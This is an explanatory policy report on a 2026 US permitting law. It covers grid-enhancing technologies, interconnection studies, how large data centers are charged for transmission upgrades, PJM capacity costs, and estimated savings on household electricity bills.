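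Electricity divides among parallel lines according to their resistance to the flow, so one line can reach its limit while the next has spare capacity. *Power flow controllers* change that resistance to push some of the power onto the emptier line. *Topology optimization* software achieves much the same by working out which switches to open or close.

Replacing the wires themselves adds more capacity. Advanced conductors have a light core that sags less when hot, and they can carry up to about twice as much power on the same towers. St. John cites a 2024 study by the University of California, Berkeley, and the think tank GridLab, which found that replacing wires widely could quadruple the pace at which the grid adds capacity by 2035. Such projects also benefit from the Act's new categorical exclusion.

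It took a law to get utilities to use these cheap tools largely because utilities earn their return on capital. A $2 million set of sensors that postpones a $100 million line saves customers money but leaves the utility's shareholders with less profit. Some other bills on ACEG's list would have let the companies involved keep part of the savings. A mandate is simpler, but a utility that installs sensors only because it has to may not use them much. Utilities also fairly point out that these tools can't replace a missing line between two regions.

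### Connecting new plants, large and small

Before a new power plant can connect, the grid operator has to check that its output will not overload the network. Engineers model the network with the plant running, then remove one line or generator at a time and check for problems. If they find any, the plant's developer usually pays for the upgrades needed to fix them. Many developers drop out when they see the cost, and each departure changes the expected power flows, so the engineers have to study the remaining projects again.

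The Act's sponsors wanted automated systems to speed up connection studies. Software can build the models, run thousands of cases and check the results with far less manual work. In 2025 MISO found that one such program could reproduce in 10 days a study that had taken its staff nearly two years. Automation cannot provide the missing equipment, though. A developer may only learn sooner that the connection costs too much, which still helps the projects behind it in the queue.

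Rooftop solar panels, home batteries and appliances that can pause for a few minutes are at the other end of the scale. A *virtual power plant* is a group of these that a company controls together through software. On a hot evening, it might discharge several thousand batteries and turn down as many air conditioners, which helps the grid about as much as starting a small gas plant would. The September bill required wholesale markets to let such groups take part.

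FERC had already ordered this in 2020, for groups as small as 100 kilowatts, or about 20 home batteries at 5 kilowatts each. Some grid operators put off full compliance until late in the decade. Local utilities also reasonably worried that if every battery on a street sends out power at once, it can overload the neighborhood transformer, which the regional operator does not monitor. Putting the requirement in statute makes further delay harder to defend, but someone still has to coordinate the regional and local grids.

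### SunZia under the old rules and the new

When Senator Heinrich presented the bill, he began with SunZia, a 550-mile line that carries power from a huge New Mexico wind farm toward Arizona and California. It needed nearly two decades to get through permitting and lawsuits. The Act would have affected each stage differently:

| Stage | What happened | What the Act would have changed |
|---|---|---|
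| Federal land | The developer applied in 2008, and the Interior Department approved a route in 2015 | A deadline for accepting the application, besides the two-year limit on the study that dates from 2023 |
| Missile range | The Pentagon objected to a route near White Sands, and the developer agreed to bury part of the line | Probably little |
| New Mexico | The state commission rejected the line in 2018 for lack of detail about the route | The developer could have turned to FERC |
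| New route | Interior reviewed a changed route from 2020 to 2023 | The same deadlines as for the first route |
| Lawsuit | Two tribes and two conservation groups sued in 2024, and an appeals court revived their case in 2025 | Probably little from the new NEPA rules, since the case concerned historic preservation |

Backstop siting, the best-known part of the transmission title, would have helped at only one of these stages, and even then FERC would have wanted the same route details that New Mexico found missing. The planning and payment rules would have made no difference, because SunZia's developer paid for the line by selling power from its own wind farm. Most of the delay occurred at the federal level, so Heinrich's example supports the Act's review deadlines more than its new powers over states.

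The Grain Belt Express fits the backstop much better. Under the Act, its developer could have taken Missouri's refusal to FERC in 2015, four years before the state approved the line.

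## Which data centers must pay for grid upgrades, and how much?

The Act requires large data centers to pay for the transmission upgrades that utilities build to serve them, and it uses the extra money to lower other customers' transmission charges. FERC still has to write the detailed rule, so nobody can yet calculate the exact charge for a given site. The rule will reportedly apply to data centers of 20 megawatts or more, a threshold far below the size of the largest AI campuses.

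### How utilities shared the cost before the Act

A new data center usually needs its own line and substation, and utilities have long charged the customer for much of that equipment. It may also need a network upgrade, such as a bigger transformer at a substation 30 miles away. Utilities have mostly treated network upgrades as part of the shared grid and spread the cost over all their customers.

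Utilities usually divide the cost of an upgrade among customers by demand. For example, a hypothetical data center might use 300 megawatts and need a $120 million network upgrade on a system where everyone else's demand peaks at 10,000 megawatts. The data center accounts for about 2.9 percent of the new 10,300-megawatt total, so it pays about $3.5 million. Other customers pay the remaining $116.5 million, although the utility would not have built the upgrade without the data center. If the utility assigned the cost directly, the data center would pay all $120 million.

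Many utilities base each customer's share of grid costs on how much electricity it draws in only one or a few hours of the year, when the whole system is busiest. A data center that switches to its own generators in those hours can reduce its share.

There are good reasons to average costs across customers, though. Severin Borenstein, an energy economist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues in *Protecting Ratepayers from Data Centers Is, Well, Complicated* (Energy Institute Blog, 2026) that assigning upgrade costs directly to a data center is simple only when it sits alone in a corner of the grid. On a real network, a new substation may also serve customers who arrive later, and a data center that needs no upgrade today may take spare capacity that others will want.

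Suppose a line has 350 megawatts to spare. A data center takes 300 of them, and the utility builds nothing. Two years later, new homes and a factory add 100 megawatts of demand, and the utility must spend $120 million on an upgrade. Under strict direct assignment, the data center pays none of it because it came first. Grid operators average costs partly to avoid deciding such cases.

### Why FERC left connections to the states

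In October 2025 the Energy Department proposed that FERC set the terms for connecting users of more than 20 megawatts to the transmission system. Those users would have paid for all of their network upgrades. The construction magazine ENR explained that the proposal faced a legal difficulty because the Federal Power Act leaves the connection of retail customers of any size to the states. The Energy Department responded that connecting to interstate transmission lines is a federal matter.

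In June 2026, FERC declined to take over these connections from the states. Instead, it issued six orders on the grid operators' transmission rules, which it clearly has the power to regulate. This probably avoided a long court fight with the states, but the orders did not fully settle who pays. *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* (Howland, 2026) reports that ratepayer advocates from five states complained that the order for PJM did not address the cost of network upgrades.

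The Act addresses who pays for grid upgrades mainly through the price of transmission service, which avoids much of the dispute over connections. A state can still decide how a data center connects to a local utility, while FERC decides the price of using the transmission system.

### What the technology companies had promised

In March 2026, technology companies set the same goal without a law, in the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge. According to a congress.wiki summary of a Senate resolution introduced that month, the companies committed to accept separate rates for their data centers and to pay for the power plants and delivery capacity built for them, whether or not they used the electricity.

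The second commitment would save other customers a lot of money if companies keep it. A utility that builds for 300 megawatts has to recover the whole cost even if the data center uses only 150, and without the commitment, other customers would cover much of the difference.

But regulators cannot enforce the pledge, and the most detailed source Borenstein could find on it was the White House press release. The pledge also covers only the companies that signed it, while many data centers belong to developers who rent them out.

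State regulators have approved large-load tariffs, which set prices and contract terms for very big customers. Latitude Media describes the ones for data centers as essentially binding versions of the pledge. The tariffs vary a lot between utilities, and some utilities have none.

### Which data centers the rule covers

The Act's payment rule applies to "computational load." FERC used the same term in a July 2026 order on grid reliability to mean the power demand of information technology equipment such as servers, storage and networking hardware, according to National Law Review's *FERC Directs NERC To File Reliability Standards That Apply To Data Centers* (2026). That definition would presumably include a cryptocurrency mine but not a steel mill that draws the same power. The Act's definition may differ in its details.

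The reported threshold of 20 megawatts matches the Energy Department's 2025 proposal. FERC has long used the same figure to separate small power plants from large ones in its connection rules. State laws on data center costs have thresholds ranging from 10 megawatts in South Dakota to 150 in Alabama, according to the policy tracking firm MultiState, which puts an average data center at about 5 to 10 megawatts. A 20-megawatt threshold would therefore exempt the average data center but include many that are too small for Alabama's law.

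Utilities have been moving in the other direction. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that the average threshold in large-load tariffs has risen sharply since early 2025, as Martucci (2026) reported in *Large-load tariffs increasingly rely on upfront payments, exit fees, ramp schedules*. A higher threshold reduces paperwork and limits the tariffs to projects that can force a utility to build a new line. But ten 30-megawatt sites in one county strain the grid about as much as one 300-megawatt campus, and a 100-megawatt threshold would miss all ten.

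Any threshold also gives developers a reason to stay just below it. A company could build a 190-megawatt campus as ten buildings of 19 megawatts, each with its own meter and its own owner on paper. FERC can prevent this by adding up all the demand at one site or under common control. A data center could also open at 15 megawatts and add another 15 a few years later, and a rule that counted only the new demand would not apply to either stage.

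Existing data centers are harder to charge for grid upgrades than new ones, though the sponsors' fact sheets and the consultants' summaries don't distinguish between the two. The upgrades for an old site are already part of the common grid, and it would be difficult to work out years later which transformer served which site. The duty to pay for upgrades will therefore probably fall mostly on new and expanding sites. An old site could still pay more if FERC sets a higher general transmission rate for all large data centers.

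FERC does not set transmission rates in most of Texas, which passed its own law in 2025 for users of 75 megawatts or more. Data centers there will presumably keep paying under state rules.

### Should the rule cover only data centers?

Technology companies have argued that regulators should treat them like any other large customer. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally favors the technology industry, made the same case about a House bill in *Ratepayer Protection Act Should Apply to All Large Electricity Users* (2026). It agreed that users of 100 megawatts or more should pay for the upgrades they need. Its only objection was that the bill singled out one industry.

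The objection is correct about the engineering. A transformer overloads at the same point whether the power goes to servers or to an aluminum smelter. A rule based on cost would therefore apply to both.

The case for treating data centers differently is that they are growing quickly and their demand is riskier to plan for. Data center developers, unlike most smelter developers, often ask several utilities for power and build at only one site, so the other utilities plan for demand that never arrives. A data center also employs few people for the power it uses, so a state has less reason to subsidize its grid connection than a factory's. These are reasons to start with data centers, but they don't justify making households pay for the grid upgrades a 300-megawatt hydrogen plant needs.

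### The exemption that passed the Senate on signing day

On December 3, the day Trump signed the Act, the Senate passed a follow-up bill that would narrow the rule by exempting data centers that mainly provide internet or cable access, telecommunications or related services. The climate blogger Brad Johnson (2026) reports in *Congress Is Fast-Tracking A New BAAJA Data-Center Loophole* that Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, obtained unanimous consent for the bill. Its text began as a technical amendment that sponsors had wanted to add before the Senate voted on the Act.

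The exemption keeps telephone companies' switching centers, which also run on servers, from being treated like AI campuses. But it also covers facilities used primarily for "information services". Earthjustice warns, in an analysis Johnson quotes, that this could include all cloud computing, the data centers that process chatbot users' requests, and the ground facilities of the Starlink satellite network, though it says the effect is uncertain.

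The warning is plausible. Since 1996, federal telecommunications law has defined an information service as the capability to store, process or retrieve information by means of telecommunications. That describes a cloud data center quite well. If courts applied this definition, the main data centers that still had to pay would be those that train AI models, and an owner could argue that even these mostly serve users. A court might instead read the phrase together with the words around it, which concern communications networks. Congress could avoid the question by naming the facilities it means.

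The House planned to consider the bill around December 8 under a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. In a draft letter to House leaders, *House Oppose Exemptions to Data Center Ratepayer Protections* (2026), opponents complain that the Senate acted without debate or a vote. The bill's exemption will not become part of the Act until the House passes the bill and the president signs it.

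### What a data center pays

Senator Heinrich promised in his summary of the September bill, published by the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, that data centers would pay for "all of their associated transmission costs". In the Rhodium Group analysis *Estimating the US Energy System Impacts of BAAJA*, King, Bower and colleagues (2026) interpreted the same text as an explicit ban on charging other customers for data center costs. After the Senate passed the final text, Edwards (2026) reported in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* that the bill directs federal regulators to make large data centers cover their electricity costs as well as their grid upgrades.

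How much a data center pays depends on how FERC combines two charges. Every user of the transmission system pays a share of the existing grid's cost, and a data center may also owe the cost of the grid upgrade it needs. Since the 1990s, FERC has generally let a utility charge a customer the higher of the two, but not both.

The Act appears to require data centers to pay for more than their own grid upgrades. *Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA* (Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the consultancy Grid Strategies, calls the September bill a major shift in transmission pricing. It says utilities would have to charge data centers more and use the extra money to reduce other customers' transmission charges. *BAAJA Is a Clean Energy Affordability Bill* (2026), by Evergreen Action, a climate group that supported the bill, says data centers would pay "their full share, and then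 some". Neither description fits a rule that charges data centers only for their own upgrades, since that would leave little or nothing to reduce other customers' charges.

Utilities recover the cost of equipment over decades, so yearly charges are easier to compare. For the hypothetical 300-megawatt data center, we assume that the existing grid costs $500 million a year to own and run, and that the $120 million upgrade adds $14.4 million a year, or 12 percent of its price, for repayment, investors' return, taxes and upkeep.

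| Pricing rule | Data center pays per year | Other customers pay per year |
|---|---|---|
| No data center | – | $500.0 million |
| Average all costs by demand | $15.0 million | $499.4 million |
| Data center pays only for its upgrade | $14.4 million | $500.0 million |
| Data center pays the higher of those two amounts | $15.0 million | $499.4 million |
| Data center pays for its upgrade and a share of the existing grid | $29.0 million | $485.4 million |

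The last row shows the most likely reading of the Act. The data center pays $14.4 million for its upgrade, plus $14.6 million for its 2.9 percent share of the $500 million grid cost. Its total is nearly twice what it would pay under averaging, and other customers save $14.6 million a year.

Averaging does not hurt other customers in this example, because the data center pays slightly more toward the existing grid than they pay toward the upgrade. The politicians usually compare $3.5 million with $120 million, which leaves out what the data center pays toward the existing grid.

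On these assumptions, other customers pay less under averaging than they would without the data center, as long as the upgrade costs less than $125 million. If it costs $400 million, they pay $32 million a year more. Under the rule in the last row, they save $14.6 million a year whatever the upgrade costs, because the data center pays for all of it.

A data center company could fairly object that it pays for its own equipment and part of everyone else's, while a factory next door pays only the average. Supporters can answer that the data center uses both, since power reaches its new transformer over the old lines. But the upgrade also becomes part of the shared grid, and other customers may use it for decades. A fair rule would give the data center some credit when other customers use the upgrade.

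### Deciding which upgrades belong to a data center

Before utilities can charge for an upgrade, engineers have to decide who caused it. They can run the same kind of study they use for a new power plant, once without the data center and once with it. If a line overloads only when the data center is included, the data center caused the upgrade.

This works well for a single large project but much less well in a place like northern Virginia, where dozens of projects arrive together and each one alone might fit on the existing lines. Grid operators deal with this for power plants by studying projects in groups and dividing the cost according to each project's effect on the overloaded equipment. FERC could do the same for data centers, though projects that drop out would cause the same trouble.

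Deciding who pays is harder for the largest new lines, because a grid operator may plan one to serve data centers, replace aging equipment and connect new wind farms all at once. The Act's rules for regional lines divide the cost among those who benefit, while its data center rule charges whoever made the upgrade necessary. A data center company will argue that an expensive line belongs under the regional rules, where it would pay only part of the cost, and ratepayer advocates will argue that the data center rule applies. FERC's choice between them could shift more money than the size threshold does.

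### How the money reaches a household

State regulators decide how a utility passes on a lower transmission charge, so it does not automatically reduce household bills. Edwards writes that states could use the revenue to reduce rates for existing customers, which suggests that they have some choice.

In states where separate companies generate and deliver power, the transmission charge is usually its own item in the retail rate, so a reduction should reach customers fairly quickly. In most of the Southeast, one utility both generates and delivers power, and state regulators have set the whole price. Customers there may not see the saving until the utility's next rate case, when regulators formally review its costs. Until then, the utility could keep some of the money unless the state acts.

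State regulators can also choose which customers benefit. They might spread the saving evenly over each kilowatt-hour, which would give factories and shops a large share, or they might give more of it to households.

The Act requires utilities to report the electricity they sell to data centers separately. Many utilities have combined those sales with sales to offices and factories, which makes it hard for outsiders to check who is paying for what. Separate figures would let a regulator compare what data centers pay with what it costs to serve them. They would also help settle the dispute among economists over whether data centers raise or lower household rates.

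### When a data center closes or never opens

A utility may spend years building equipment for a customer that then leaves. Borenstein lists bankruptcy, changes of strategy and better locations as reasons a data center might not last. The equipment stays on the utility's books, and other customers normally pay the remaining cost.

If the company behind the hypothetical data center cancels after the utility has spent $80 million of the $120 million, and the company had posted a $50 million guarantee, other customers would have to cover the remaining $30 million unless someone else can use the equipment. If the data center opens but closes after five years, and the utility was recovering the $120 million evenly over 40 years, $105 million remains unpaid.

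State tariffs increasingly deal with this through three kinds of contract terms, as the title of Martucci's article indicates. Upfront payments cover early spending. Exit fees cover some or all of the remaining cost if a customer leaves. A ramp schedule commits the customer to a level of demand for each year, so that the utility does not build for 300 megawatts while the customer uses only 40. According to MultiState, Florida's 2026 law goes further by protecting other ratepayers from the risk that a data center of 50 megawatts or more fails to pay.

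Guarantees also discourage requests from developers who were never likely to build. In 2025 Ohio regulators approved a tariff that requires new data centers served by the utility AEP to pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years. Requests then fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. Some of the dropped requests may have been for real projects that moved to other states, but a shorter, more reliable list of requests makes it easier for utilities to avoid building equipment nobody needs.

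Who backs a guarantee matters as much as its size. Developers often put each data center in a separate company that has few other assets, so that company's guarantee is worth little if the project fails. A bank's letter of credit or a guarantee from a wealthy parent company is much safer. But strict terms favor the largest technology companies, since a small developer may struggle to raise $120 million in security before construction starts.

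Evergreen Action says the Act keeps families from paying if a data center shuts down or is never built. That protection probably depends at least partly on the states.

### The Ratepayer Protection Floor

Goggin and colleagues describe the Ratepayer Protection Floor as a set of further policies that states could implement. Evergreen Action calls them minimum safeguards and says they go beyond what many states do now. The name is a little misleading because a floor normally applies everywhere, while this one protects customers only where state regulators adopt it.

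Congress left the choice to states partly because state regulators control retail contracts, so they can require a data center to post security with its local utility or pay for a minimum amount of power each month. A federal order to state agencies would also invite a constitutional challenge, because the Supreme Court has held that Congress cannot command state officials to carry out a federal program. Congress can require them to consider a policy, as it has often done in energy law.

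States that already have strong tariffs may gain little from the Floor. It should help more in a state where a small commission faces its first gigawatt-scale proposal and has no contract terms of its own. A federal model saves months of work, and a commission that rejects it will probably have to explain why. But states also compete for data centers, and one that wants to attract them can decline to adopt the Floor.

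The Act also sets up federal technical assistance for local governments that are considering a data center. Local officials often negotiate with companies that know far more than they do about power demand and utility costs. Independent advice could help them ask for better terms, although it gives them no new power to refuse a project or set electricity rates.

### The bills Congress did not pass

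Members of Congress had proposed several other payment rules in 2026. They disagreed mainly over whether FERC or the states should do the work:

| Proposal | Threshold | Costs | Who would apply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schiff's bill | Reportedly 50 megawatts | Connection to the transmission system | FERC |
| House Ratepayer Protection Act | 100 megawatts | Generation, transmission and local distribution | States, if they chose to |
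| Heinrich's GRID Savings Act | Above 100 megawatts | Transmission | FERC |
| The Act | Reportedly 20 megawatts | Mainly transmission | FERC, with optional state protections |

Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the *Energy Cost Fairness and Reliability Act of 2026* on May 18. It would have ordered FERC to issue a final rule on connecting large users to the transmission system. A month later, FERC declined to take that step and left those connections to the states.

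The House took the opposite approach. Its Ratepayer Protection Act, H.R. 9340, would have required every state regulator to consider a standard under which data centers of 100 megawatts or more pay the full cost of the grid upgrades they need, according to Broadband Breakfast's *House Committee Approves Package to Address Data Centers’ Growing Energy Demands*. A supporter on the committee said the bill put President Trump's pledge into law.

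An early version of the bill covered every project with a peak demand of at least 100 megawatts. *House Panel Narrows Bill To Protect Ratepayers From Data Center Hikes* (Davidson and Portuondo, 2026) reports that committee leaders narrowed it to data centers in July, and that the change might anger technology companies and lead to lawsuits. Google and Microsoft supported the bill anyway.

The House passed the ratepayer protection bill 417 to 3 in September. The bill was easy to vote for because it lets each state say no. Howland (2026) reported in *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* that the research firm ClearView Energy Partners thought the bill would "largely reinforce" a change already happening as more states adopted large-load tariffs.

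Heinrich then blocked the bill in the Senate because it did not go far enough, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans*, and offered a different measure, presumably his *GRID Savings Act of 2026*. That act would have confirmed FERC's authority over the connection of large users. It would also have let companies voluntarily pay for major transmission lines in return for transmission service, the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources said. Latitude Media noted that the act would reopen the argument over federal and state powers.

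The House bill covered more kinds of cost than the Act does, including new power plants and local wires, which can cost a utility more than the transmission upgrade. Adopting the bill's standard could therefore have protected a state's customers more fully, but a state that preferred to attract data centers could have considered the standard and declined to adopt it.

Two weeks after blocking the House bill, Heinrich and the other sponsors introduced the permitting bill. It kept his earlier proposal's focus on transmission but replaced voluntary payments with a mandatory charge. Much like the House bill, it left the protections that only states can provide optional. If the Act's threshold is 20 megawatts, it covers much smaller data centers than any of the three rival bills would have.

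## Will the charges keep other customers' bills down?

The charges should lower what other customers pay for transmission, but an average household would probably save only about $9 to $25 a year. Data centers can affect bills much more through the price of power itself, which the federal rule does not cover.

### The $55 billion estimate

Goggin and colleagues estimated that data centers would pay $55 billion for transmission under the September bill, $35 billion more than the roughly $20 billion they might pay under current policy. Edwards reported that Senator Heinrich's office cited these figures and said they covered the next decade. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that funds policy research, supported the paper.

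The estimate covers only the change in federal transmission pricing, not whatever states add through the Ratepayer Protection Floor, so the total could be higher. The total could also be lower, because FERC has not yet written the charge, developers may build fewer data centers than expected, and the follow-up bill before the House would exempt some of them.

A rough check suggests that the estimate is about the right size. The hypothetical 300-megawatt data center would pay $14 million a year more under the likely reading of the Act than under averaging. Raising an extra $3.5 billion a year would take 250 such data centers, or 75 gigawatts, and the Berkeley forecast implies roughly 100 gigawatts of new connections between 2024 and 2030. The example's costs are invented, so the match may be partly luck, but the calculation does show that the extra revenue depends on developers building most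 of the forecast data centers.

*A Plan for American Electricity Affordability* (Hughes, 2026) equates $125 billion in savings with about $900 per household, which implies about 139 million households. If households received all of the $35 billion, at $3.5 billion a year, each would save about $25 a year, or $2 a month.

But businesses pay for transmission too. Households use about 1,460 terawatt-hours a year (10,500 kilowatt-hours each), or 37 percent of the electricity that customers other than data centers used in 2024. If households got 37 percent of the savings, each would save about $9 a year. Their share could be somewhat larger, because utilities usually divide transmission costs according to peak demand, and households use a lot of power on the hottest and coldest days. The savings would start small and grow as more data centers open.

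### What a household pays for

At the July 2026 price of 18.31 cents per kilowatt-hour, an average household pays about $1,920 a year for electricity. The retail rate covers the cost of generating or buying power, carrying it over long distances and distributing it locally, as *Nine Ways to Address the Energy Impacts of AI Data Centers* (2026) explains. In more detail, the bill contains these parts:

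| Part of the bill | What it pays for | Does the federal charge reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Fuel and other costs of generating power, or the wholesale price | No |
| Capacity | Keeping enough power plants available, a separate cost in PJM and some other markets | No |
| Transmission | High-voltage lines and substations | Yes |
| Distribution | Local wires, transformers and meters | No |
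| Other charges | Taxes, efficiency programs, and storm and wildfire costs | No |

*BAAJA, data centers, and (un)affordability*, a critique by two academics (Kircher and Cha, 2026), puts transmission at about 15 percent of retail bills. That is about $290 a year for the average household. A saving of $9 to $25 would cut the transmission portion by 3 to 9 percent and the whole bill by about 1 percent at most. By comparison, the 4.9 percent price increase in the year to July 2026 added about $90.

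Kircher and Cha point out that for the other 85 percent of the bill, the Act mostly offers voluntary steps for states. They conclude that the protection is only as strong as the state commissions, and that utilities have a lot of influence over many of them. They also note that the payment rule covers only electricity. If a gas utility extends a pipeline to a data center's private power plant, the utility's other customers could have to share the cost.

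The gap in distribution costs probably matters least, because the largest data centers use few local wires. A smaller site of 20 or 30 megawatts might need a new substation, but utilities commonly charge the data center for at least part of the cost. The cost of power is a much bigger gap, and it is easiest to see in PJM.

### The price of capacity in PJM

PJM's capacity auction pays power plants to be available in a future year. As in the energy market, the last plant needed generally sets the price for all of them, so a small increase in demand can be very expensive when few spare plants are left.

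In July 2026 PJM bought 138,318 megawatts of capacity for the year from June 2028, according to PJM Interconnection's *PJM Capacity Auction Procures 138,318 MW of Generation Resources* (2026). At that volume, each $10 increase in the daily price per megawatt costs customers about $505 million a year. The price reached its legal cap, yet PJM fell further short of its target reserve, as Howland reported in *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows* (2026). Julia Hoos of the research firm Aurora Energy told Howland that the system was failing to bring in new power plants or get customers to cut demand.

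Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, attributes $6.3 billion of that auction's cost to data centers. It also attributes to them nearly half of the $63.6 billion total for the last four auctions (Howland 2026, *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*). That is around $30 billion in one region, while the Act's charge is supposed to raise an extra $35 billion from the whole country over ten years.

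The yearly cost per household is also much larger than the saving from the Act. PJM serves about 66 million people, or about 26 million households. If households pay 37 percent of the $6.3 billion, as in the calculation above, each pays nearly $90 a year. The true figure is somewhat lower because data centers pay part of the $6.3 billion, but it is still several times the $9 saving that the same method gives for the Act.

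FERC cannot simply charge data centers for higher auction prices, as it can for a new transformer. Most of the extra money goes to existing power plants, and customers across the region pay it. If Ohio made its data centers pay for new plants, households there would still face a higher auction price when data centers in Virginia used up the spare supply.

PJM has therefore proposed to buy new capacity through a separate backstop auction. *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* (Howland, 2026) reports that data center demand in the region could grow by 70 gigawatts by 2038. PJM said the plan would work only if states protect their retail customers from cost shifts. In October, the Energy Department urged PJM to track which data centers are delayed, reduced or canceled, so that the customers responsible for new power plants pay for those plants (Howland, 2026, *DOE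 presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*).

Such tracking matters because a backstop auction can buy too much power. ThinkSet, a consultancy's magazine, warns that utilities may overbuild for data center demand that never arrives, making the system more expensive than necessary. If they build too little, there may not be enough power for everyone. The Act's charge prevents neither mistake because it pays for lines, not power plants.

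Data centers may not deserve all the blame for PJM's prices. Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Full of Cold Air*, rebuilt the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy. They estimate that errors in PJM's model cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027, and they think poor auction design was the main reason bills in the region rose by about 20 percent. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells research on AI data centers and their power supply.

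The two explanations are compatible. If PJM's model leads it to buy more capacity than it needs, each new data center raises the price more than it should. Fixing the model would then save customers money regardless of who caused the growth in demand, but it would not supply 70 gigawatts.

### Who pays for the lines in PJM?

The Act should help more with power lines. Utilities in seven PJM states started more than 150 local transmission projects to serve data centers between 2022 and 2024, according to a Union of Concerned Scientists report covered by Energy Central. They approved about $4.4 billion of such projects in 2024, nearly half of it in Virginia. At the 12 percent yearly cost used in the earlier example, the 2024 projects cost about $530 million a year.

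Other customers share these costs, often getting little in return. In June 2026, Maryland lawmakers backed a complaint to FERC by the state's ratepayer advocate, who argues that PJM makes customers pay for data center transmission lines that do not benefit them (Howland, 2026, *Maryland lawmakers back data center transmission cost complaint at FERC*).

Regulators had begun to act on such complaints before the Act, though not consistently. Utility Dive's *Trendline on Transmission* reports an order requiring Dominion, the main utility in northern Virginia, to charge data centers directly for some transmission costs. It also reports that FERC approved Duke Energy's rules for large users despite concerns about cost shifts. A single federal rule would make the treatment more uniform. Maryland would benefit most if FERC applied the rule to a line that crosses the state to serve data centers in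 Virginia. The Act's regional cost sharing and its data center charge are most likely to conflict over such a line.

Part of the problem is that FERC and state commissions use separate methods to divide transmission costs, as Harvard ELI's *Extracting Profits from the Public* (2025) describes. Roughly, the federal method sets how much each utility owes, and the state method sets how much of that each type of customer pays. If the two methods measure demand differently, a data center can add to the utility's costs without paying a matching share. The paper also warns about confidential contracts between utilities and data centers. The Act's charge and reporting requirement should reduce the cost shifting from this mismatch, but a state can still approve a discount in a confidential contract.

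### When a large customer lowers other people's rates

Some evidence suggests that data centers can reduce household bills. Watten and colleagues found slightly lower residential prices in states where data center capacity grew, because the new customers helped pay for existing power plants and wires.

The consultancy E3 (2026) argues that data centers are especially useful for keeping other customers' bills down because they use the grid steadily. Suppose a megawatt of plants and lines costs $150,000 a year to keep available. A data center that averages 80 percent of its peak use spreads that cost over about 7,000 megawatt-hours, or 2.1 cents per kilowatt-hour. A group of households that averages 40 percent of its peak spreads it over half as many, or 4.3 cents per kilowatt-hour. If both paid the same price per kilowatt-hour, the data center would subsidize the households.

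In practice, large customers usually pay partly according to their peak demand, so regulators decide who gets this benefit. E3 says the benefits depend on suitable system conditions, fair rate structures, and how well utilities fit the new demand into the grid. E3's earlier white paper, *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), examines how data centers have affected rates so far and reviews several regional markets. A membership organization, presumably a trade group, paid for that paper.

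Whether the charges keep other customers' bills down depends most on whether the utility has spare capacity or can add more at a reasonable price. When a utility has idle plants, almost everything a new customer pays above the cost of fuel helps cover existing costs. If serving the customer requires new plants, they may cost more than the old ones. The customer also has to stay long enough to pay for the new plants, and its rate must cover the costs it adds.

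PJM does not meet the first condition, because it could not buy the reserve it wanted even at the capped price. The MIT study found larger price increases in states that had deregulated power generation, which fits this account. Where a single utility builds its own plants, new demand does not directly raise what older plants earn, and a state commission can make the data center pay for new plants.

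The Act deals with one of these conditions. Under its likely reading, a data center's transmission payments will always exceed the transmission costs it adds, whether or not the lines had spare capacity. No federal rule guarantees the same for power plant costs, so the evidence that large customers lower rates applies better to regions with ample power supply than to PJM.

### Forecasts for the Act as a whole

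Forecasts for the whole law show larger savings than the charge alone would produce. Kolus, Gaffney and colleagues (2026) modeled several of the law's main provisions for Rhodium Group in *The Impact of Permitting Reform on State-level Residential Electricity Prices and Bills* and found that household bills would be $41 to $66 (2 to 3 percent) lower in 2035 than without the law. The average household would save $196 to $334 in total through 2035. King and colleagues estimated savings of $50 to $78 a year by 2040 in an earlier run based on the September bill.

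A large part of these savings comes from new power lines that give customers access to cheaper plants. Kolus and colleagues found savings of $13 to $48 in 2035 from the transmission provisions alone. The remaining $20 to $30 or so comes from the data center charge, cheaper gas pipelines and protection for wind permits combined, so the charge may account for only part of it.

Kolus and colleagues also modeled a charge that probably lowers other customers' bills more than the federal rule will. In their model, utilities can't shift data center infrastructure costs onto other customers, and in the New York results data centers pay for new generating capacity as well as transmission. In reality, data centers will have to pay for new plants only where states or grid operators require it. However, Kolus and colleagues call their results conservative because they left out other provisions that probably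 also reduce bills.

*Projected Effects of the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act*, from the Washington research institute Resources for the Future, found that the provisions it modeled would cut the average yearly cost of the power system by 3.5 to 7 percent. Kircher and Cha calculate from that result and Rhodium's that a household would save $3 to $6 a month, and that the savings would take years to arrive. They say people could hardly tell such a saving from the weather's effect on their bills.

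NRDC's *BAAJA Electric Sector Modeling* (2026) objects that the other models credit the law with all the benefits of regional planning, although FERC's Order 1920 already required much of that planning. The objection is fair, but the order's benefits were also uncertain because states and utilities were challenging it in court. NRDC, an environmental group that wanted major changes to the bill, also points out that the models generally assume the same electricity demand with and without the law.

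If faster approvals lead companies to build more data centers, demand will rise, and wholesale prices will rise wherever supply cannot keep up. Some of the bill's supporters said it would not help data centers at all, but Heatmap's *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026) says this is untrue. A model that assumes fixed demand includes what data centers pay toward the grid but leaves out any price increase caused by the additional data centers.

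### Consumer advocates, utilities and data center companies

Consumer advocates generally want data centers to pay their own costs but doubt that one law can make that happen. Mike Jacobs of the Union of Concerned Scientists argues that no single politician or agency, federal or state, has the authority to keep all data center costs out of household bills. In *Talk on Data Center Reform is Cheap. Our Electricity Bills Are Not*, Jacobs (2026) says that utilities and data center companies could solve the problem themselves but have passed up many chances to do so. He wants regulators to assign costs to the customer who causes them, or at least to a separate class of similar customers.

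Power suppliers have mixed interests. Todd Snitchler of the Electric Power Supply Association, which represents competitive power suppliers, told Newsweek that the bill would be a win for consumers and grid reliability. These suppliers benefit from faster permits, and those in PJM also earn high auction prices, which the charge does not change.

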